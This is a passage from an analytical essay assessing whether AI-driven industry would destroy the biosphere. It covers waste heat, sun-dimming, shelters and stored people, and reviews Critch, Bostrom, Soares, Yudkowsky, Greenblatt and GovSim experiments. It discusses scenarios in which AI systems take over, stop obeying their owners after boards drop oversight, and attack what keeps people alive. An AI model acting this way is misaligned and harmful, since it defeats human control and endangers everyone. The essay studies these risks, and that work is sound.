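Industry in low orbit is also close enough to affect the air. Satellites there last about five years and then burn up, leaving fine particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a US government simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by 1.5 K and altered the ozone hole. A million Starmind satellites at 40 kg per kilowatt would weigh 7 million tonnes. If they all burned up after five years, 1.4 million tonnes would come down each year, 140 times the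 simulated amount. Factories farther out would avoid this problem.

### Dimming the Sun

Aligned actors could also cool the planet by blocking sunlight. Earth absorbs 238 W/m² of sunlight, so offsetting 10 W/m² of waste heat means blocking about 4% of it. The planet would have to reflect about 33% of the sunlight it receives instead of 30%.

One method is to spray sulphur compounds into the upper air, where they form a reflective haze. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally, releasing about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooling the world by around half a degree for a year or two. At its thickest, the haze offset 3 to 4 W/m². Offsetting 10 W/m² would require continuously maintaining about three times as much haze. That would take more than three times the sulphur, because particles in denser haze grow larger and fall out sooner. Aircraft could probably start this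 within a few years.

The other method is a shade in space. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed placing a cloud of thin discs between the Earth and the Sun. He estimated that the discs would weigh 20 million tonnes and block 1.8% of the sunlight. A cloud that blocked 4% would weigh nearly 50 million tonnes and take about half a century to launch at a million tonnes a year.

Blocking some sunlight would not restore the old climate. Climate modellers have simulated a world with four times the pre-industrial CO₂ and about 4% less sunlight, which keeps the average temperature at its pre-industrial level. Rainfall fell by about 4.5%, and the tropics were cooler and the poles warmer than in pre-industrial times. Using shade to offset waste heat would produce a different pattern, because the heat comes from industrial sites while the shade falls everywhere. Places near the factories might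 stay too hot for people while distant farmland became too cold. If the shade came from sulphur haze, it would also damage the ozone layer.

The more waste heat industry releases, the more sunlight aligned actors would have to block. At 20 W/m² of waste heat, they would have to block 8% of the sunlight the planet absorbs, and at 60 W/m² a quarter, leaving much less light for crops. After fewer than five doublings from 10 W/m², waste heat would equal all the sunlight the planet absorbs. Offsetting it would then require total darkness, and plants would have died from lack of light long before that point.

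An indifferent AI would also benefit from the cooling without helping to provide it. Every watt of heat that aligned actors offset lets the AI release another watt before its own machines overheat. Dimming the Sun could give people a few more years to stop a growing industry, but it makes little sense as a permanent solution if the industry keeps growing.

### Cleaning up while pollution continues

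Cleaning the air has the same weakness. If factories emit *E* tonnes of a pollutant a day, nature removes a fraction *n* of what is in the air each day, and cleaning plants remove a further fraction *c*, the amount settles at

*M* = *E*/(*n* + *c*).

For a gas that lasts about a day, *n* is about 1, so halving the pollution would mean cleaning all the affected air every day. If a pollutant lasts ten years, removing a tenth of it each year is enough. Either way, pollution returns to its old level if emissions double.

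Cleaning outdoor air would take an enormous amount of energy because there is so much of it. If aligned actors wanted to filter the lowest kilometre of air over all the world's land once a week, the fans alone would need about 25 TW, even with very low-resistance filters. That is more than humanity's present energy use. Supplying eight billion people with 10 litres of filtered air a second each would take about 8 GW, roughly 3,000 times less.

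Water is similar. Purifying all the water in the world's rivers as it flows, at 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, would take about 14 terawatts. Purifying 30 litres a day for each person would take about 30 gigawatts. Protecting people indoors takes so much less energy than protecting the whole environment that aligned actors under pressure would probably abandon fish and forests long before they abandoned people.

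Filters at the source are cheaper still, but an indifferent AI would have to agree to install them or be forced to. Repair works best once the pollution has stopped, as in the Iraqi marshes. It can't bring back a species that has died out unless someone has kept living specimens or frozen cells.

### Storing people

*The strategy-stealing assumption* mentions storing people as a last resort without working out how. The obvious method is to cool them until chemical reactions almost stop. Ice damages cells, so researchers replace much of the water in tissue with a kind of antifreeze and cool the tissue into a glassy solid.

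Cryopreservation works for embryos and some small organs. Clinics routinely store human embryos, and in 2025 a baby was born from an embryo frozen in 1994. In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys for up to 100 days, rewarmed them and transplanted them into rats, which survived. Nobody has revived a whole mammal from cryogenic temperatures. Cryonics companies have preserved several hundred people since 1967, all after legal death, and nobody knows how to revive them.

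Another idea is to scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software. In 2024, scientists finished a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves.

If either method worked, storage would take little power. Keeping a frozen body at liquid-nitrogen temperature probably takes around a hundred watts, about a hundredth of the power needed to grow a person's food. Some craters near the Moon's poles are colder than liquid nitrogen, so bodies stored there would need no refrigeration. Frozen sperm and eggs take up almost no room, and Vivos planned a "Cryovault" for them in its shelters. Storing these cells would preserve the human species but would not save anyone now alive.

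Most people would probably refuse storage. They would have to give up the life they know, trust strangers or machines to wake them, and accept a procedure that might kill them. Many would also doubt that a copy running on a computer would be them. Cryonics has attracted only a few thousand customers in more than half a century, although its price and poor prospects of revival explain part of that.

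Storage also removes one of Christiano's reasons for keeping people alive, because AI systems can't consult a frozen person. Some people would have to stay awake to make decisions for everyone else, which would give them enormous power.

### Shelters under attack

So far, the opponent has been indifferent to people. One that wants them dead would attack whatever keeps them alive, and each response has an obvious target:

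| Response | Likely target | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed shelters | Power supply | Air in small sealed rooms becomes dangerous within days, and crops die within weeks |
| Industry in space | Launch sites and satellites | Aligned actors lose computing power or have to produce more on Earth |
| Dimming the Sun | Aircraft or shades | Haze clears in a year or two, and most of the warming returns within about a decade |
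| Stored people | Coolant supply | Containers start to warm after weeks or months |

Stored food and backup reactors would help shelters last longer. Spreading people across many shelters would also help. If 500 shelters each had only a 1% chance of surviving, and their fates were independent, at least one would have a 99% chance of surviving. That might save the species, but about 99% of the people in the shelters would still die. A capable attacker would also look for a weakness that all the shelters shared, such as the same software or air filter, and their fates would then no longer be independent.

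Ruining the environment first makes shelters easier to attack, because the attacker may only have to break a seal or a cable. Shelters therefore need machines outside that can defend them as well as repair them. If aligned actors lose the fight outside, the shelters will probably fall soon afterwards.

An unaligned AI might have reasons not to attack people. Thompson (2025), an economist, models a superintelligent AI that wants to acquire as much as possible. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how badly each AI treats them. If a single AI rules everyone, it benefits from everything they produce, as a long-lived dictator does, so it gains by leaving them enough to stay productive.

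The argument is strongest while people produce something useful to the AI. People in sealed shelters can hardly flee, and once machines can do all their work, feeding them may cost far more than their work is worth. An AI might still leave them alone because an attack would take a lot of resources or could provoke retaliation. Aligned actors can influence both, for example by burying shelters deep and keeping machines that could strike back.

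### Life without the biosphere

Even if everyone survived, people would lose most other living things. Biologists have named about two million species and think several million more exist. The seed vault on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen holds more than 1.3 million samples, but they come from only about 6,000 plant species, and the vault stores no animals or microbes.

Indoor life would also be hard on many people. Popular Science's *Humans could survive underground* reports that people isolated in caves without light have slept for up to 48 hours at a time. Lamps and a fixed routine can prevent much of that, and vitamin D supplements can replace some of what sunlight does, but none of these can replace going outside.

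People in sealed shelters would also have nothing to fall back on if the machines failed. Today, some people could still farm, fish and drink from streams. In the shelters, a failure would threaten everyone, and whoever controlled the air supply could control the residents. Residents might keep their votes and property but be unable to leave, or to live for long, without the operators' cooperation.

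## Scenarios and expert judgements about whether AI would destroy the biosphere

Nobody has seen an industry run by AI, so people who ask whether one would ruin the biosphere mostly write scenarios. A scenario can show that each step could follow from the last without breaking the laws of physics or requiring people to act absurdly, but it can't show that the whole sequence is likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario comes true about 11% of the time. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to happen, even though it also makes it easier to believe. The ending can still be likely if many different scenarios lead to it.

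### The production web

Andrew Critch tried to show exactly that in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a year after he and Krueger published the Human Fragility Argument. His main story, the "production web", goes roughly like this:

1. Software firms sell an AI assistant that can manage a company's staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
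2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with each other. With robot factories, they can soon make almost anything without buying from outside.
3. They replace their remaining workers and give them generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, so most people are pleased.
4. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose track of what they are doing. Courts can't find any harm, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, who are getting bargains.
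5. People finally become certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are everywhere, well defended and bound up with people's basic needs, and nobody can stop them.
6. The companies no longer have to please anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and people die.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In another version, governments do require detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the rest relax theirs to keep up. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who leads and even if one person wanders off for a while. If he is right, shutting down one reckless company would achieve little because a competitor would take its place, so governments would have to reduce the pressure to compete.

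The physics in the last step is partly wrong. Ordinary industry can't use up the oxygen, and Critch leaves out heat, which is a much tighter limit. Farmland is the most believable item on his list.

He also wrote a fast version, in which automated factories take six hours to assemble and each produces five more a day. If each covered a square kilometre, the descendants of one factory would cover all the world's land in under 11 days. In Binder's model of an automated economy, output doubles only about once a year. The fast version therefore depends on manufacturing technology that nobody has, whereas capable AI and ordinary competition would be enough for the slow one.

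### Solar panels on the fields

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a similar scenario, with dates, in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans and sort their scenarios by who, if anyone, intends it. In the scenario where no one intends it, humanoid robots become common in 2027, making up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities, and people befriend them. By 2028 or 2029 the public is arguing about whether robots are sentient, and some countries give them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which later hold office.

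In one scenario, robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon account for most production and consumption, and humans become a minority of voters. In more and more regions, solar panels become a more profitable use of land than crops. Food supplies shrink, and pollution that harms people but not machines rises in some places. Robots kill the humans who protest violently, and most other humans starve within a few years after farming ends.

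The dates look much too early. If big cities hold a billion people, 2% would be about 20 million humanoid robots, more than four times the number of industrial robots at work in 2024. To outnumber eight billion people by 2030, the humanoids would have to double in number about every four months from then on. Software could outnumber human voters faster because it needs no body, but a parliament would surely see that owners could gain votes by copying their software.

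The farmland step is more convincing economically. American solar developers already often pay farmers several times the usual rent for cropland. Panels still cover well under 1% of the world's fields, partly because people want only so much electricity. A machine industry that kept growing would remove that limit. The world has about 0.19 hectares of cropland per person. At a yearly rent of $2,500 a hectare, within the range solar developers pay, the land that feeds one person would cost about $470 a year. Most people in rich countries could afford that, but hundreds of millions elsewhere couldn't, and rents would rise as machines bid for more land. Whether people starve in this scenario depends mostly on whether they still have an income or valuable assets.

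### Where people lose the power to object

Both stories depend on a point at which people see the danger but can no longer do anything about it. In the production web, this point comes between steps 4 and 5, and Critch describes the result in more detail than the cause. Until then, the companies have to satisfy shareholders, customers and governments, so the scenario requires all three to lose their influence over the companies before the food runs out.

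In an exchange under Critch's essay, Paul Christiano said that if a company's AI does what its shareholders want, and they are short of food, he would expect it to put as much effort into securing food as into building factories. He would also expect an obedient AI to explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch answered that boards would give up their oversight voluntarily. At first the automated chief executive checks in with the board regularly. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to skip them, even though it warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree to stop. Critch also pointed out that small flaws compound: if each of a million steps preserved 99.99% of what people wanted, practically nothing would be left.

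Small flaws only accumulate like that if they mostly push in the same direction and nobody corrects them. Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while leading them to their deaths is a textbook case of misalignment. This seems right, because a board that has skipped its meetings for three years can still call one when its members are going hungry. If the AI then refuses to change course, the deaths happen because it doesn't obey its owners, though competition may explain why people built it and gave it so much freedom.

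Another commenter thought governments were the bigger obstacle to the scenario. The commenter argued that leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction, and that AI advisers, if honest, would warn leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. Critch replied with a case of two rival cultures. In one, a group that puts efficiency above human values gains influence too gradually to alarm anyone. That group's country pulls ahead, and the rival country has to imitate it.

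If energy use doubled every one to two years, solar panels would need as much land as all the world's fields after six to twelve years, and food prices would probably rise well before that. People would be worried for years while they still had votes, property and armies. Having rights doesn't guarantee quick action, as the neighbours of the Memphis turbines have found. But those neighbours are a few hundred thousand people asking for cleaner air, whereas a worldwide food shortage would also affect presidents and shareholders.

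The gradual path is coherent if AI systems stop obeying their owners, or if most wealth and votes pass to machines before the shortage begins. It is much harder to believe if people keep most of the property and their AI systems stay obedient.

### Critch's estimates

In 2024 Critch put the chance that humanity won't survive the development of AI at about 85%, made up of two separate risks:

- About 35% for losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems in a way that leads to extinction. He put most of this, 28%, before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
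- A further 50% for gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI after that, and dying out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He put 40% between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

By these figures, humanity has a 65% chance of getting past the early danger and would then have a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of dying out gradually. Critch doesn't divide the 50% between pollution, depletion and war, so he gives no estimate for environmental destruction alone.

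In the 2021 discussion, he gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would relax their control of AI until everyone died, some time this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI. Less than four years later, he put a similar risk at 50%. The definitions aren't quite the same, and AI advanced quickly in between, but an estimate that changes this much rests on little that anyone can measure.

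Critch expects the gradual path mainly because he thinks some people will accept it. He calls their attitude successionism, the view that it is acceptable for machines to replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they die too. From talking to hundreds of colleagues, he believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, hold this view. These conversations aren't a survey, and people who say they accept extinction might object once food runs short.

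One commenter on the 2024 estimates doubted there would be time for a slow death, because AI advanced enough to replace the whole economy would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident. Critch replied that he had already counted any loss of control under the 35%, and that the slow path could run until 2050. His reply clarifies where the estimates count loss of control, but it doesn't address quick deaths from AI that people still control.

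Another argued that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They lack agreement on whether they are heading for it and what would prevent it, but AI could help with both over the years a gradual decline would take. This is probably the best objection to a figure as high as 50%.

Critch proposes building up industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare and farming, so that somebody powerful has a commercial interest in keeping people alive. When a commenter asked how those industries would keep their political protection once humans had no economic, political or military power, Critch agreed that they couldn't. Another commenter worried that machine industries would buy up all the resources anyway, leaving none for hospitals.

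### The fast path

In the other family of scenarios, one AI or a few become far more capable than humanity and then rebuild the Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that was sure of winning might not attack people directly. It might cover the planet with solar panels, reactors, rocket launchers and computers with cooling towers, perhaps within days or weeks. People would die because their habitat was gone.

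Covering the world's land with solar panels within weeks, as Bostrom imagines, is impossible with today's technology. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so making enough panels in two weeks would take about 200,000 TW, slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If panels took a hundredth of the energy to make, it would still take about 2,000 TW, roughly the heat output that would warm the Earth by 3 K once feedbacks are counted. Bostrom's timescale needs something like the technology he assumes, which is tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule.

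*But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the basic reasons why an indifferent AI would kill people. The biosphere contains energy that the AI could burn. If the AI left the biosphere alone but captured all the Sun's light with a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun), the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another that could become a rival, so killing them would be safer for the AI.

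Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is close to Freitas's figures, but it means that burning the whole biosphere would yield only about as much energy as a week of sunshine. Building a Dyson sphere is a much better reason to destroy the biosphere, though it lies far in the future even for a fast-growing industry. The worry that people might build a second superintelligence is a reason to control them, which doesn't require ruining their air. A commenter on Soares's post argued that several AI guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the human.

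In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Soares also argue that an AI that kept adding power stations and computers would make the planet too hot for people long before it ran out of uses for the power. Of all the fast mechanisms, this one has the best support from physics. Boiling the oceans, as people sometimes describe it, would be slow, and people would die of heat and hunger long before it finished. To boil the oceans away within ten years, industry would have to release about 20,000 W/m² more than the planet could radiate, which is about sixty times the average sunlight.

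### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that Soares should quantify the argument. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. The main drawback of keeping the Earth liveable would be delay, probably closer to a month than a year. He thought the by-products of rapid industry were a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

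The AI could eventually spread to other galaxies, but the universe is expanding, and each year a few more distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. If this process takes about ten billion years, a month's delay would lose the AI only one part in 120 billion of what it could have had.

A delay of one month may be an underestimate. Stopping at the 3 K heat ceiling (4 W/m² with feedbacks) rather than at the edge of a runaway greenhouse (about 60 W/m²) means giving up nearly four doublings of industry on Earth. If industry doubled every year, that could delay expansion into space by up to four years, though less if the AI started building there early. If industry doubled every week, the delay would be about a month. But even a four-year delay would mean a loss of only one part in 2.5 billion, so Christiano's conclusion holds up well.

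A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as preserving ruins and treating fictional characters well. An AI that cared even slightly about keeping people alive could therefore do so using almost none of its resources. Christiano thought it about 50% likely that a takeover would involve billions of deaths.

All this assumes that the AI has no serious rivals. Suppose several AI systems are fighting over the solar system and each one's industry doubles every year. If one of them waits a month to spare the Earth, its industry will be 6% smaller than its rivals' at every later date, or half the size if industry doubles every month. In an otherwise even fight, a 6% disadvantage could make it lose everything. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI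 takeover.

Habitat asymmetry could matter in a close race between AIs. An AI that has already won would gain almost nothing by ruining the Earth, but for one still in a close race, gaining a few weeks could be decisive, and concern for people is a handicap. The rivals could all agree to wait without any of them losing its place, but they would have to trust each other or be able to check that the others were waiting. Aligned actors would be in the same position and would have much more to lose.

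### A hole in the Dyson sphere

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes the claim that the solar system is big enough for everyone. Earth covers 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time, for $77, the same fraction of his fortune. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise won't spare Earth just because it has plenty of energy.

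Yudkowsky also argues that people could not buy the sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work one country needs for its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and cuts its less productive neighbour's from 50 hours to 45. The calculation assumes that the neighbour's people will go on existing and keep their land. When the land is worth more than their work, the stronger country may gain more by taking it. He points out that horses could not use trade to avoid being replaced by cars.

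He is right about trade, at least for the whole planet. The sunlight that reaches the Earth comes to about 21 megawatts per person. Turned into electricity at 20% efficiency and sold at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would be worth nearly $2 million a year, which each person would have to offer to keep it. Growing one person's food under lamps takes only 12 kW, or about $5,000 a year at the same price. People who still had something to sell might therefore be able to afford to live in a shelter, but not to preserve the biosphere.

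Yudkowsky's $77 comparison shows that an AI won't necessarily spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. He points out that Arnault could afford only about two billion such gifts, and that there are many more than two billion things he might spend $77 on. But Arnault does spend on what he likes. For example, he and LVMH pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. Christiano claims that an AI that humans built and trained on human writing could easily care slightly about humans. Arnault's refusal to pay strangers at random is no evidence against this claim, and Yudkowsky says he is answering only the argument from size.

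The disagreement is ultimately about what an AI would want. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also thinks an AI with a slight liking for something human-like might build improved imitations of people and let the real ones die. A commenter on his post suggested that AI trained on human culture might learn a general respect for beings that already exist, which would protect people even if the AI had no special fondness for them. There is very little evidence on either side, because nobody has studied the settled preferences of an AI that could take over the world.

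### Odds after a takeover

The most detailed estimate is Ryan Greenblatt's, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that misaligned AI has already seized effectively all power. He then guesses that, on average, about half of the people alive at that point would die, and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

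| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI that actively wants to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but a quarter of people die on average | 5% |

The industrial figures come from a calculation by Greenblatt. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares slightly or because it expects a reward from someone who does, such as aliens it might meet later. He puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at about 20%, because the AI might be in a hurry, be racing other AI systems, or neglect such a minor goal. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly 70% for a small motive that works. He lowers the remaining 30% to 25% because the AI might have a strong motive to keep people alive or might not want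 to expand quickly.

A reader who accepted the reasoning replied that the chance of even a slight motive was at most 10 to 15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from about 70% to 10%, and raises the danger from industry to about 90% unless some strong motive prevents it. The estimate therefore depends on a guess about AI psychology, and people who know the arguments well disagree about that guess by a factor of six or more. Greenblatt has also lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover, which he put at about a third in 2023.

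An AI that cares slightly about people may keep them alive but still let nearly every other species die. Redwood Research notes that an AI could destroy the biosphere and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Leaving the Earth its sunlight takes about 1,700 times as much power as growing food under lamps for eight billion people. Both are tiny fractions of the Sun's output, but an AI that cared only about keeping humans alive would have no reason to use the larger amount.

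### Language models sharing a lake

Researchers can at least test how current AI systems treat a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model play fishermen who share a lake. In two other versions, the copies play shepherds who share a pasture or factory owners whose waste pollutes a river.

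The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The fish that are left then double in number, up to 100 tons again. If the lake holds *h* tons, the most the group can take without shrinking the stock is

*f* = *h*/2,

which is 50 tons for a full lake, or 10 tons each. If everyone takes 12 tons, the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and the lake is empty in the third month. A run counts as a success if the resource lasts for 12 months.

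Most of the fifteen models depleted the resource in every run. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it in 53.3% of runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and asking them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same made the resource last longer. In another test, a newcomer who cared only about its own profit joined four agents that had been cooperating for three months. GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

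These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are little guide to what current ones would do. Later work has mostly changed the game rather than settled the question. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies groups that use up energy they will need later, and cites experiments in which better reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were scarce, they wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but then voted them down. More time to reason and a stocked treasury at the start each helped somewhat.

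*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closer to a contest between unequal groups, because one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool. But that agent still needs the resource, as does GovSim's selfish newcomer, which loses its income when the lake is empty.

A test of habitat asymmetry would need some agents who live on the fish and others who don't, with a reward for the second group if it drains the lake. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues found that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of greed, so agents who all need fish should do better as they learn to plan ahead. That lesson could reverse for an agent that doesn't need fish, because it might plan ahead perfectly and drain the lake on purpose.
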